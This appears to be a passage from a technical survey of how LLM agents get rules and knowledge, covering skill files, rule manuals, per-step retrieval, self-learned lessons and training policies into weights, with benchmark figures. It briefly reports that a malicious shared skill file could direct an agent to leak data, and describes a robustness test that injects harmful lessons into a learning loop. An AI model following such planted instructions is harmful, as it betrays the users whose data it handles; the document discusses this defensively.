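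An agent with hundreds of skills can't keep all of them in its prompt, so it loads them in stages. Anthropic illustrates this with a skill for PDF documents:

1. When the agent starts, the prompt contains the name and description of every installed skill, but none of the instructions.
2. A user asks for help with a PDF form. The model judges from the description that the PDF skill is relevant and reads its SKILL.md file.
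3. That file mentions a separate document about filling in forms, and the model reads this as well.
4. The model then carries out the task. It can run a program from the folder that lists the form's fields, without loading the program or the PDF into its prompt.

Agent Skills estimates about 100 tokens for each skill's name and description, and recommends fewer than 5,000 for its instructions. At those sizes, an agent with 100 skills starts with about 10,000 tokens of descriptions and has about 15,000 after loading one skill. Loading every skill would take more than 500,000. Anthropic's estimates are lower, at about 50 tokens for a description and 500 for a file of instructions.

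Loading in stages keeps the prompt short, but the model has to recognise from a brief description when it needs a file. In RPMS, a program selects the rules based on the goal type. If there are only a few rules, a developer can load them all and avoid selection.

Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, did this for a simulated bank's customer-service agent. The benchmark, which belongs to the tau-bench family, has 698 documents totalling about 195,000 tokens. Its standard system prompt (the text that stays at the start of every request) already contains a general policy, and Lim and colleagues added three skill files:

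- The file on banking procedures lists the preconditions, tools and ordering constraints for each operation. For example, a customer can't get a higher credit limit while a dispute is pending.
- The file on customer interaction divides a conversation into understanding the requests, sorting them, verifying and acting, and confirming the result. The agent should identify all the customer's requests before it chooses what to do.
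- The file on finding knowledge explains when and how to search the bank's documents. Many tools have names with random digits, such as close_bank_account_7392, so the agent can't guess them and has to look them up.

The three files come to about 4,600 tokens, less than 3% of the length of the bank's documents. The program loads them once, and the model provider's cache reduces the cost of sending them again at every turn. Lim and colleagues used the same files with five models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. This shows that text is easy to reuse with different models, though not that every model benefits from it.

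### What its supporters concede

Someone has to write new rules for each environment. *KnowAgent* describes this work as slow and labour-intensive, even with GPT-4's help. For ScienceWorld, Yuan and colleagues say they had to rewrite only the domain and environment tiers, but the universal rules they print for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld also differ. One ALFWorld rule explains what "Nothing happens" means, while the ScienceWorld version explains how to rephrase a command after "No known action". The belief state needed new fields too, because a ScienceWorld agent moves between rooms and can carry several objects.

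Rules can also be wrong. Yuan and colleagues warn that an incorrect or incomplete rule can make an agent systematically produce invalid actions, in ways that are hard to diagnose. One example is *KnowAgent*'s mistaken rule about placing an object in the microwave before heating it, which its prompts repeat for cooling and cleaning. In a sample game that Shridhar and colleagues print, the player cleans a cloth at the sink without ever putting it down there. *StateFlow* (2024), which also uses hand-written instructions for ALFWorld, correctly states that the agent doesn't need to open the microwave or fridge, or put the object inside. Correcting the mistake in a prompt takes a minute, but someone has to notice it first, and the game's reply, "Nothing happens", doesn't show that a rule caused the failure.

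Skill files are easy to share, so they can also spread harmful instructions. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill could direct an agent to leak data, and recommends reading every file in a skill from a less trusted source before using it.

The most basic limitation of rules in the prompt is that they cannot block an action. In Lim and colleagues' formal definitions, skill files lengthen the prompt but do not change the set of possible actions. A skill file can state that the agent must verify a customer's identity before changing an account, but the agent can still call the tool that makes the change without doing so.

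The same is true of RPMS, although Yuan and colleagues describe its rules as enforcing feasibility. Its published algorithm returns whatever action the model chooses, without comparing it with the belief state, so the agent in the apple run could try to open the fridge before going to it. The sample prompt for that step has an entry for "heat" but none for "open", and its belief state shows an empty hand but no location. The prompt includes a rule that "Nothing happens" means a precondition was not met, but the rule doesn't identify which one, and the agent guessed wrong. A program could have caught the error before the action reached the environment, because the belief state had no record of a move to the fridge.

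## The case for retrieving knowledge at each step

When the agent in the apple run tried to open a distant fridge, its prompt had an entry for "heat" but none for "open". A system that retrieves knowledge at each step would have searched its store for an "open" entry before the agent acted.

One argument for retrieving knowledge at each step is that no prompt can hold everything. Even Lim and colleagues' simulated bank has hundreds of documents, and a real bank has far more. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 4.94 million rules, of which the team's hardware could fit at most 2,000 into a prompt. Long lists are also hard for models to use. When Yu and colleagues raised the number of rules in the prompt from 100 to 1,000, the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 45% to 30%. Selecting a few rules with an ordinary search program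 did not help. Accuracy was only 21% to 29%, because rules are harder to find than facts, as explained below.

Even a prompt with room for everything would contain the same text at every step, although the agent needs different knowledge as the task proceeds. At the start of the apple task, it needs to know where people keep apples, and when it reaches the microwave, it needs to know not to put the apple inside.

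A store is also easy to update, because adding an entry does not require retraining the model. The agent in *TTSE* (2026) has one list of facts about its environment and another of tips, and in one setting the program revises both about every ten tasks. Different models can share a store too. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026) filled a memory with a large model's successful runs in a simulated kitchen. When they gave this memory to a smaller model, its success rate rose from 27% to 42%.

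### What to store and how to search it

Stores differ most in how general their entries are. A rule covers many situations, but the model has to work out how it applies to the current one. A past trajectory, a record of the actions and observations in one attempt, shows exactly what to do but fits fewer situations. A state-to-action record is a single step of a trajectory, with a situation and the action that came next. Documents such as the bank's often mix general rules with particular facts.

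*HiPlan* (2025) argues that retrieving whole trajectories adds noise to the prompt. But in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) retrieved whole, unprocessed trajectories, including failed attempts. With four trajectories in the prompt, an 8-billion-parameter model completed 64% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 4% without them. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that the examples show the model how to write actions and divide a goal into parts, which would help even if the objects are in different places.

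The query determines whether the results can change during a task. *Open-Ended Instructable Embodied Agents with Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2023) introduced HELPER, a household agent that uses the user's instruction as the query to retrieve similar instructions and the programs that carried them out. The instruction stays the same throughout a task, so searching again would return the same examples. *JARVIS-1* (2023) describes a Minecraft agent whose query combines the task with what the agent currently sees. *HiPlan* uses both the whole task and the current milestone as its query.

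The model can also write its own queries. In *Reason Before You Retrieve* (2026), a model that answers questions about images chooses which part of the store to search and then writes the query. After reading the result, it decides whether to search again.

A drawback of frequent searching is that each new result replaces text the model was using. Ferraz and colleagues compared a single search at the start with a new search at every step, using four trajectories in the prompt in both cases. Searching at every step raised the success rate from 63% to 71% on the easier ALFWorld tasks but lowered it from 65% to 56% on the harder ones. They suggest that the model loses track because its past actions stay in the prompt after the examples that guided them are gone. The program must also reprocess the whole prompt whenever the examples change.

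Keyword search, most often with the BM25 formula, ranks entries by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search ranks them by similarity of meaning. Yu and colleagues combined the two by calculating 1/(60 + rank) for each entry in each list and adding the two values. An entry ranked third in both lists (2/63 ≈ 0.0317) therefore scores higher than one ranked first in one list and tenth in the other (1/61 + 1/70 ≈ 0.0307).

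A structured key compares fields, such as the type of task or the object in hand, instead of free text. *RIMRULE* (2026), which concerns agents that use software tools, combines structured keys with embeddings. A program first removes rules for tools the agent doesn't have, then ranks the rest by similarity. A model can also pick rules from a list itself, but *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (2023) reports that even GPT-4 struggled when the list was long and unstructured. The paper's remedy was to group the rules under tags that the model could name.

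### From similar tasks to similar scenes

*LLM-Planner* (2022) is an early example of retrieval by task. Its store contains 100 household instructions, each with a plan. The program embeds the new instruction, finds the nine nearest stored instructions by Euclidean distance and puts them in the prompt with their plans. For "cook a potato", a plan for cooking an egg is more useful than one for cleaning a plate. In a test on the 100 stored tasks, 41% of the model's plans matched the correct plan exactly. With nine random examples, only 17% did, so most of the benefit came from choosing relevant examples.

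*LLM-Planner* also makes a new plan when an action fails or a subgoal takes too long. The prompt for the new plan lists the completed subgoals and the objects seen so far. But the search for examples still uses only the instruction, so the nine examples stay the same. Later systems, such as RAP (Kagaya et al., 2024), retrieved records of the agent's own experience. Ferraz and colleagues cite RAP as a forerunner of their method.

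Li and colleagues' system, GiG, instead searches for a similar scene. At each step, a program turns the observation into a graph whose nodes are objects and whose links are relations such as "cheese on top of table". A small neural network converts the graph into an embedding. During training, the network learns to place consecutive scenes from one run close together and scenes from different runs far apart. For a scene a, the next scene p from the same run and a scene n from another run, the main part of the training loss is

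max(0, ‖z_a − z_p‖² − ‖z_a − z_n‖² + 1)

where z is a scene's embedding. The loss is zero only when the squared distance to the other run's scene exceeds the squared distance to the next scene by at least 1.

The memory contains 50 successful runs. When the agent reaches a new scene, the program finds the closest stored scene and, if the distance is below 0.1, adds the action that followed that stored scene to the prompt. Li and colleagues chose this threshold because consecutive scenes in a run are usually closer than that. If no stored scene is close enough, the program adds nothing, whereas a search for the top few entries always returns something, even if it is irrelevant.

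The embedding describes the scene but not the goal, so the prompt also includes the stored run's goal, and the model judges whether the action fits. This lets an agent making a burger reuse a cutting step from a sandwich recipe.

The memory helped most in a version of the kitchen where the agent must do other work while food cooks. There, it raised DeepSeek-R1's success rate from 59% to 86% and that of a large Qwen3 model from 72% to 82%, but left Gemini 2.5 Flash at 66%. In the simpler version, where all three models exceeded 90% without the memory, it changed their success rates by at most four points, up or down.

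Li and colleagues left the memory out of their ALFWorld tests, arguing that past runs are of little use when objects are in random places. Ferraz and colleagues saw large gains on the same benchmark, but their model completed almost no tasks without examples, while GiG completed 91% to 97% without the memory. A weak model can still learn how to write the commands from a run in another house, but a strong model may have little to learn from it.

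### Checking memories against the situation and the rules

RPMS, whose rule manual always goes into the prompt, also has an episodic memory. Yuan and colleagues filled it by running the agent on 140 practice tasks, and they kept it unchanged during the tests. It has 233 entries of three kinds:

| Kind of entry | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success snippet | 64 | the actions an agent took to find a mug and heat it |
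| Failure lesson | 157 | taking a potato from a countertop failed; the agent must be at the location, and any container must be open |
| Verified schema | 12 | to cool an object, hold it at the fridge; it stays in the hand |

Each entry has two structured keys. The goal signature contains the type of task, the object and the destination. The state signature contains the agent's location and what it was holding. At each step, the program selects entries in three stages:

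1. It compares goal signatures. The type of task must match exactly, but the object and destination may match loosely. Entries that score above a threshold go on to the next stage.
2. It checks the agent's hand. An entry recorded with an empty hand passes only if the agent's hand is empty now, and an entry recorded with a full hand passes only if the hand is full.
3. It compares the remaining entries with the active rules. If an entry recommends an action that breaks a rule, the program deletes it. If the conflict is only possible, the program adds a warning and leaves the decision to the model.

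The success snippet about the mug shows why the program checks the agent's hand. An agent recorded the snippet when its hand was empty, and it includes picking up the mug. An agent that already has a mug could follow this advice and look for another one, so the program drops the entry. But the check is coarse because it ignores the agent's location and doesn't distinguish between holding the right object and holding something else.

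The state signature printed with the mug snippet also omits the agent's location. It records only the empty hand, although the first action is "open fridge 1". A model that copied the snippet while the agent stood in the middle of the room would repeat the mistake from the apple run. Yuan and colleagues made the check stricter for ScienceWorld, where the agent must be in the right room, have an instrument if the recorded agent needed one, and be no more than one step behind the recorded progress.

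In the third stage, rules-first arbitration, a rule always overrides a memory that contradicts it. For example, a memory might recommend putting an apple in the fridge to cool it. The manual describes cooling as a single command that leaves the apple in the agent's hand, so the program deletes the memory. Rules take priority because a command works the same way in every house, while a memory may depend on circumstances that no longer hold. This makes sense if the rules are correct. But if the manual contained *KnowAgent*'s mistaken rule about putting food in the microwave before heating it, the program could delete every accurate memory of heating food.

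In the apple run, the search found no matching memories. The store does contain the failure lesson about the potato, from a task with the same type and destination. That lesson would have been useful when the agent tried to take an apple from the fridge without first going to the fridge. Matching the object less strictly would have retrieved the lesson, but might also have retrieved irrelevant entries for other tasks.

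### Turning retrieved actions into probabilities

The systems above all put the knowledge they retrieve into the prompt. *Agent Planning with World Knowledge Model* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses retrieved knowledge to change the probability of each action directly.

Their store comes from expert trajectories in the training tasks. For every step, a language model writes a short summary of the situation, such as "You are checking sofa 1 and there is a newspaper 1 on it." The program stores this summary with the action before it and the action after it. Qiao and colleagues also train a second model, called the knowledge model, to write such summaries for new tasks. Each decision then has five steps:

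1. The knowledge model summarises the present situation.
2. The program finds the records whose previous action is the one the agent has just taken, and selects the N records with the most similar summaries. Qiao and colleagues set N to 3,000.
3. It counts how often each available action came next. If action a came next in Nₐ of the records, its retrieved probability is p_know(a) = Nₐ/N.
4. It reads the agent model's own probability for each action, p_agent(a).
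5. It chooses the action with the highest weighted average:

aₜ₊₁ = argmax over a of [γ · p_agent(a) + (1 − γ) · p_know(a)]

The weight γ determines how much the agent model counts, and Qiao and colleagues used values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7.

Suppose the agent has just taken an apple from the countertop and must heat it, and γ is 0.5. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Action | Agent model | Records with this next action | Retrieved probability | Weighted average |
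|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat apple 1 with microwave 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.250 |
| go to microwave 1 | 0.25 | 2,400 | 0.80 | 0.525 |
| go to fridge 1 | 0.25 | 600 | 0.20 | 0.225 |

The agent model rates heating the apple at once highest, but this would fail because the agent is still at the countertop. The records change the choice to going to the microwave. They also separate the two "go to" actions, which the agent model rates equally because the method reads only the probability of an action's first token.

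The records can't always correct the model. If the model gave heating a probability of 0.90 and the other two actions 0.05 each, the averages would be 0.450, 0.425 and 0.125, and the agent would try to heat the apple from the countertop. With γ at 0.4, heating would score 0.36 and going to the microwave 0.50, so the agent would correctly go to the microwave. Unlike SayCan's multiplication, a weighted average can select an action that never appears in the records. This helps when the right action is new, but it also means the records do not enforce preconditions.

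This design spares the agent from having to read the retrieved information or decide whether to follow it. When Qiao and colleagues put the state summaries into the agent's prompt instead, the agent did worse than with no summaries at all. In unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms, 30% of the full system's runs contained an invalid action, compared with 45% for *KnowAgent*. This difference can't be attributed to retrieval alone, because the full system also trains the agent to use a written guide to each task.

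The method takes about two and a half times as long as running the agent model alone. It also requires access to the agent model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Because the records come from the training tasks, they helped more in familiar rooms than in unfamiliar ones.

### Why rules are harder to find than facts

A rule may share neither words nor a topic with the situation it applies to, whereas a question usually shares words or at least a topic with the passage that answers it. *Improve Rule Retrieval and Reasoning with Self-Induction and Relevance ReEstimate* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question that mentions an environmental law in California requiring recycling. The rule needed, that a person must obey legislation that applies in their region, mentions neither California nor recycling because it uses placeholders such as "Legislation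 Y" and "Region Z". The question may also not state the relation the rule depends on.

The same problem arises in household tasks. A search for "put a hot apple in fridge" would probably rank "apples are often in the fridge" above "go to a container before opening it". The agent in the apple run needed the container rule, which doesn't mention apples, fridges or heat.

A single search can also miss rules when a task needs several in a row. Two of Yu and colleagues' deliberately odd rules are that a happy person goes to the forest and that anyone who enters a forest catches fire. If the question is what will happen to Anna, who is happy, a search can find the first rule, but the second becomes relevant only after the model has applied the first. This seems a strong argument for searching at each step, but repeated searching alone is not enough. With 10,000 rules, two methods that searched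 up to four times answered 18% and 20% of questions correctly, about the same as a single search.

One remedy is to make the query look more like a rule. Huang, Sun and colleagues have a language model draft a rule that might apply, then search for stored rules that resemble the draft. The draft can be wrong as long as it is general enough to resemble the right rule. With this method, embedding search ranked the right rule first in 77% of cases in a criminal law test, up from 9%, but in only 12% of puzzles about family relationships, up from 2%. The model can then rerank the results by judging whether each rule fits the facts of the question.

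*RIMRULE* translates both the rules and the query into the same set of fields, so differences in wording matter less. *RuleMem* (2026), which concerns agents that remember long conversations, compares the question only with each rule's conclusion. It then uses the matched rule's conditions as queries to find relevant facts, and a language model discards facts about the wrong person or thing.

A rule that is similar to the current situation may still not apply. In *From Events to Reasoning* (2026), a matching rule is only a candidate until a program checks that its conditions hold in the current state, including details such as units, times and exceptions. This check suits rules for drawing conclusions, but a planning agent often needs a rule because its condition does not hold. For example, "Be at the fridge before opening it" matters most when the agent is somewhere else. A filter that kept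 only rules with satisfied conditions would remove this rule in that case, so a planning system has to treat an unmet precondition as something for the agent to fix.

DynaRule, a system by Yu and colleagues, trains the model itself to search for rules. The model writes a special marker whenever it needs another rule, and its internal state at that point serves as the query. The retrieved rules replace the earlier ones. With 10,000 rules, DynaRule answered 57% of questions correctly. Developers can add new rules without retraining the model, and accuracy was still 50% on rules not used in training. But the method requires access to the model's weights, and the model must learn to search before it can use the store.

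## The case for rules learned from experience or trained into the model

Someone has to write the rules in hand-written manuals and searchable rule stores, and do it again for each new environment. People also make mistakes, such as *KnowAgent*'s rule about putting food in the microwave before heating it. Some researchers therefore have the agent write its own rules based on what happens when it acts. Others train rules into the model's weights so that the model can follow them without reading them.

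### Lessons from failures and successes

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, describe an early agent that writes its own rules. It works in three stages:

1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks. When it fails, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. A program saves every attempt.
2. GPT-4 reads the saved attempts and maintains a list of lessons. It compares failed attempts with successful ones at the same task, and also looks for patterns among successes at different tasks.
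3. For a new task, the prompt contains the whole list and the most similar successful attempts. The agent gets one try.

In the second stage, GPT-4 can add a lesson, edit one, or vote for or against one. A new lesson starts with two points. It gains a point for each edit or vote in favour and loses one for each vote against, and the program deletes it at zero. GPT-4 may change each lesson only once per batch of attempts, so a single misleading batch can't remove a new lesson.

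The lessons that Zhao and colleagues quote are mostly task procedures. One is to consider an object's nature and typical use when searching for it. With this lesson in its prompt, an ALFWorld agent looked on the stove burners for a pan and found it at once, while a ReAct agent searched drawers, countertops and cabinets and ran out of time.

With GPT-3.5 choosing the actions, the success rates were:

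| Agent | HotpotQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28% | 40% |
| Lessons only | 36% | 50% |
| Similar successful attempts only | 31% | 55% |
| Both | 39% | 59% |

Lessons helped more with question answering, and past attempts helped more with household tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that question answering benefits from general guidelines, while household tasks depend on specific actions that an example can show.

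They also tried lessons that people had written after carefully studying the agent's mistakes. On HotpotQA, the agent scored 39% with GPT-4's lessons and 32% with either the human-written lessons or GPT-3.5's, so only GPT-4's lessons did better than the human-written ones.

Two systems from 2024 organised such lessons further. AutoGuide, by Fu and colleagues, generates guidelines for particular states and selects those that suit the agent's current state. AutoManual uses a team of model-driven agents to write a whole manual. A Planner acts by writing code and works with a Builder to turn the results into rules. A Consolidator merges or deletes rules when the list gets too long, and a Formulator sorts them into a Markdown document. People supply only a simple example of the output format. The finished manual is the same kind of document as Yuan and colleagues' hand-written manual for RPMS.

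### Playbooks that grow by small edits

As a list of lessons grows, it becomes harder to keep up to date. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a method in which a model rewrites all its notes after every task. At one point the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

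Their own system, ACE, never rewrites the whole text. It keeps a "playbook" of separate entries, each with an identifier and two counters for how often the entry has helped or misled the agent. A cycle of learning has four steps:

1. A Generator attempts a task and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
2. A Reflector reads the attempt and extracts lessons from its successes and errors.
3. A Curator turns the lessons into a few new or revised entries.
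4. Ordinary code merges these entries into the playbook and removes near-duplicates, which it finds by comparing embeddings.

The same language model plays all three roles, so the playbook contains no knowledge from a stronger model.

The main test was AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. With DeepSeek-V3.1, a ReAct agent completed 64% of the normal tasks. A playbook built from training tasks raised this to 76% when the Reflector could see the correct answers, and to 75% when it had only signals such as whether the agent's code had run. When the model rewrote the playbook in full each time, the rate was only 67%, so most of the gain depended on small edits. GPT-5.1, a newer model, improved from 62% to 67% with a playbook built in advance, and to 73% when the system kept updating the playbook after each test task.

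Long playbooks are expensive because they add many input tokens. The DeepSeek agent's input rose from about 172,000 tokens per task to 366,000 with the playbook. In a separate test with GPT-5.1, the provider's cache supplied 92% of the input tokens, which cut input cost by 83%. Caching would also make a shorter prompt cheaper, so using the playbook still costs more.

### Learning rules from wrong predictions

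ExpeL and ACE rely mainly on a language model's judgement of what went wrong. *WALL-E* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests each rule against recorded results before keeping it. It learns rules of action semantics, specifically the conditions under which an action fails.

WALL-E uses one language model as the agent and another as a world model, which predicts what an action will do. For a state sₜ and a proposed action aₜ, the world model f first predicts whether the action will succeed and then predicts the next state:

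(predicted result, predicted next state) = f(sₜ, aₜ)

If the world model predicts failure, the agent revises its plan before acting. This is useful only if the predictions are right. The system therefore improves them in repeated rounds of rule learning:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and a program compares each predicted success or failure with the real one.
2. A language model reads the real transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and its result, and proposes new rules. A rule must apply to objects in general and explain how to check it.
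3. The model compares all the rules with the transitions and revises or drops any that conflict with them.
4. The model translates each rule into a Python function. Given a state and an action, the function returns whether the action should succeed, an explanation and a suggested correction.
5. A program runs the functions on the recorded transitions. It deletes any rule that makes a wrong prediction, then selects a small set from the rest.

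The selection favours rules that correct the world model's errors. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if rule i corrects wrong prediction j, and 0 otherwise. The program chooses xᵢ (1 if it keeps rule i) and yⱼ (1 if a kept rule corrects prediction j) to maximise

Σⱼ yⱼ − λ Σᵢ xᵢ, subject to yⱼ ≤ Σᵢ xᵢaᵢⱼ

The weight λ is a very small penalty for each rule, so correcting one more error matters more than having one rule fewer. In practice, the program repeatedly adds the rule that corrects the most remaining errors. Suppose the world model made five wrong predictions. Rule A corrects the first three, rule B the third and fourth, and rule C the first and second. The program picks A, then B. It drops C because A already corrects the same errors, and it stops because no rule corrects the fifth. It would also drop a true rule about something the world model already predicts correctly.

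Eleven rules remained for ALFWorld. Under one, heating fails if the agent is not holding the object. This contradicts *KnowAgent*'s rule but matches the environment. Another requires the agent to be at a container to open it. In the apple run, WALL-E's function for this rule would have returned a message that the agent was not at the fridge and should move there first.

However, the list is incomplete. It has no rule for "cool", and none that requires the agent to be at the destination before putting something down. Either the world model already predicted those cases correctly or the training runs never exposed the error. A developer who switches to another model may therefore need to learn the rules again.

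The finished rules exist as both text and code. The text goes into a model's prompt, where the model may still misapply the rules. The code runs after the world model makes a prediction and overrides the prediction if the two conflict. It works much like a guard, except that it corrects predictions during planning instead of checking the agent's actions before they reach the environment.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much the rules contributed by removing parts of the system and running it on 24 Minecraft tasks, such as making a diamond sword. They used GPT-4o and rules learned on other tasks.

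| Agent has the rules | World model | Success rate | Replanning rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | none | 37% | 35.4 |
| No | without rules | 38% | 33.5 |
| Yes | none | 61% | 23.1 |
| No | with rules | 69% | 15.8 |
| Yes | with rules | 67% | 16.6 |

Looking ahead barely helped until the world model had the rules. The rules added 24 points when the agent had them and 31 when the world model did. This is strong evidence that the rules help, but weaker evidence about where to put them. There were only four test tasks at each of six difficulty levels, and tasks involving gold account for three quarters of the eight-point gap between the two placements. The experiment also doesn't compare rules written as text with rules written as code.

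In Minecraft, the set of rules stopped changing after only four rounds of three training tasks each. The rules corrected between 87% and 100% of the wrong predictions collected from the test tasks, depending on the type of action.

On ALFWorld, WALL-E completed 95% of tasks with GPT-3.5, compared with 74% for ReAct. This difference combines the effects of rules and of looking ahead, which Zhou and colleagues didn't separate on ALFWorld as they did in Minecraft. RAFA, an earlier planner that predicts future states without learned rules, also scored 95%.

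WALL-E also requires some human work. For ALFWorld, the researchers wrote scripts that turn the game's text into a structured state, with fields such as the agent's position and the item in its hand. The functions depend on these fields for their checks.

### Training on runs that follow the rules

Training can teach a model how an environment works without anyone stating the rules. Ferraz and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on successful ALFWorld runs, and it completed 94% of the test tasks, compared with 90% for the benchmark's scripted expert.

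*KnowAgent* combines training with explicit rules. Its cycle has four steps:

1. The model attempts the training tasks with the action rules in its prompt.
2. A program keeps the runs that ended in a correct result. For HotpotQA, it also removes runs with invalid actions or actions in the wrong order.
3. After the first cycle, the program merges the new runs with the previous ones. If there are several for the same task, it keeps the shorter.
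4. The program fine-tunes the model on these runs, and the improved model starts the next cycle.

The cycle ends when performance stops improving. The order check matters because a run can reach the right answer despite a mistake, and training on that run would teach the model the mistake too. The aim is to make the model better at using the rules, not to remove them from the prompt.

With a 13-billion-parameter model, *KnowAgent*'s rules alone brought success in unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms to 38%, and training raised it to 59%. FireAct, which fine-tunes on GPT-4's runs without explicit rules, reached 50%. At 70 billion parameters, the two methods were almost equal, with 78.4% for *KnowAgent* and 77.6% for FireAct. These figures may slightly favor *KnowAgent*, because its published algorithm uses the test set to decide when to stop training.

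The same work compares rules written by people with rules written by GPT-4. The two sets use the same actions and differ only in the transitions they permit. HotpotQA scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, and ALFWorld scores are success rates.

| Model size | Author of the rules | HotpotQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | people | 33.47 | 20.15 |
| 7 billion | GPT-4 | 25.22 | 18.66 |
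| 13 billion | people | 39.26 | 52.24 |
| 13 billion | GPT-4 | 25.72 | 51.49 |

On ALFWorld, GPT-4's rules worked about as well as human-written ones, perhaps because the two sets were similar. On HotpotQA, GPT-4's rules allowed less repetition of actions, which hurt performance on questions that need a long series of searches. At both sizes, the model with GPT-4's rules also scored below FireAct, which had no rules. Bad rules may therefore be worse than none, although the two methods also used different training runs.

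The experts who wrote the "human" rules in this comparison had GPT-4's help. The ALFWorld scores are also lower than the same system's main results of 29% and 59%, and the paper doesn't explain why.

These results seem to contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, whose agent did better on HotpotQA with GPT-4's lessons than with human ones. One likely explanation is that GPT-4 read records of the agent's successes and failures for *ExpeL*, but wrote the rules for *KnowAgent* from general knowledge about the task. If so, the case for self-written rules depends on the model learning from real attempts.

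### Moving a policy document into the weights

The length of company policies is another reason to train rules into a model. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that real policy prompts can reach about 50,000 tokens. Its method replaces the policy document in the prompt with a short identifier and trains the model to behave as if the full document were still there.

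A language model first sorts the policy's statements into facts, instructions about behaviour, simple conditions and complex conditions. It then generates training text to suit each type:

- For every type, it writes paraphrases and questions with answers, which help the model remember the policy.
- For instructions about behaviour, it writes model responses that follow them.
- For complex conditions, it invents many specific cases and works out the answers. An airline's baggage policy, for example, becomes a series of passengers whose fees the model must calculate.

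The model trains on all this text, and then on worked examples of complete tasks.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on artificial policies in which they could control the depth of nested "if" conditions. The table shows success rates with five types of task and 30,000 worked examples.

| Model | Nested conditions | Policy in the prompt | Worked examples only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
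| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 7% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 1% | 52% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 53% | 36% | 47% |

Training greatly improved the older model, which could barely follow the policy in its prompt. The newer model could already follow it fairly well, and training made it somewhat less accurate but shortened the prompt by up to 97.3%, which would reduce 10,000 tokens to 270. The method also needs a lot of data. With only 1,000 worked examples, the newer model scored 16% on the policies with three nested conditions.

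On tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the full method scored 28.7%, compared with 27.0% for putting the policy in the prompt, and its prompts were 35% shorter. The percentages are consistent with a test of 115 tasks, which would make the gain two tasks in a single run. Liu and colleagues had the agent solve each request directly instead of talking to a simulated customer, so these scores aren't comparable with ordinary tau-bench results.

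A newer method trains an agent's own lessons into its weights. For *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), the researchers collected runs from ALFWorld and tau2-bench, a successor to tau-bench, and summarised the action formats, successful strategies and common mistakes. They then used two copies of the same model. The teacher has the summary in its prompt and the student does not, and training makes the student imitate the teacher. Apart from scaling factors, it minimises

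β · KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student) + α · ‖h_teacher − h_student‖²

The first term measures how far the student's probabilities for the next word differ from the teacher's. The second compares the two models' internal states, h. The weights α and β set the importance of each term. Training updates only newly added parameters, and afterwards the summary is no longer needed.

Zhang, He and colleagues measure how much of the summary's benefit survives its removal:

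recovery = (trained score − original score) / (score with summary − original score)

On ALFWorld, training recovered about 100% of the summary's gain for two models and about 130% for a third, which did better after training than with the summary in its prompt. The results on tau2-bench were poor. Putting the summary in the prompt raised one model's success rate only from 60.3% to 64.7%. Training with one version of the method raised the rate from 60.3% to 62.0%, or 39% of that gain, and training with another lowered it to 56.3%.

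Training can also damage a model's other abilities. With one 20-billion-parameter model, both versions of the method recovered nearly all the benefit on ALFWorld's household tasks, but one version kept 95% of the model's original performance on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, while the other kept only 23%. A developer who tested only household tasks would not have seen that loss.

### When the agent learns the wrong rule

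An agent that writes its own rules can learn false ones and then follow them consistently. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, the agent's HotpotQA score fell from 39% to 29% when GPT-4 also read the agent's reflections on its failures while writing lessons, possibly because some of the reflections contained invented explanations. The lower score was slightly below the 31% that the agent scored when given similar successful attempts but no lessons.

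Chance events cause a different kind of error. In Minecraft, gathering resources at night often fails because of hostile creatures, but sometimes works. WALL-E learned that gathering at night always fails. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't represent an action that succeeds only some of the time.

Supporters reply that a system can check its rules. ExpeL uses votes, ACE counts how often each entry misleads the agent, and WALL-E deletes any rule that contradicts a recorded result. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) describes a system in which the model must name, for each procedure it learns, the situation that triggers it, a way to verify the result, the limits of its use and the episodes that support it. A person or program can then trace a bad rule to those episodes.

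ACE also tolerated a surprising number of harmful lessons. Zhang, Hu and colleagues deliberately instructed the Reflector to produce them while the system learned to label financial documents. Normal learning raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3%. With a harmful lesson at every fifth step, accuracy still reached 76.1%. It fell below the starting point, to 66.7%, only when every lesson was harmful.

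None of these checks can make up for missing feedback. On the same financial task, ACE raised accuracy to 76.7% when it learned during the test and saw the correct answer after each question. Without the answers, accuracy fell to 67.3%. The agent could not tell which of its labels were wrong, so some of its lessons were wrong too.

Whether an agent can learn a rule from experience therefore depends on the kind of rule. An attempt to heat an apple fails if the agent isn't holding it, so the agent can learn by acting that it must pick up the apple first. But if a booking tool accepts changes without the customer's confirmation, the agent can't learn from successful bookings that it must ask for confirmation, so someone has to provide that rule.

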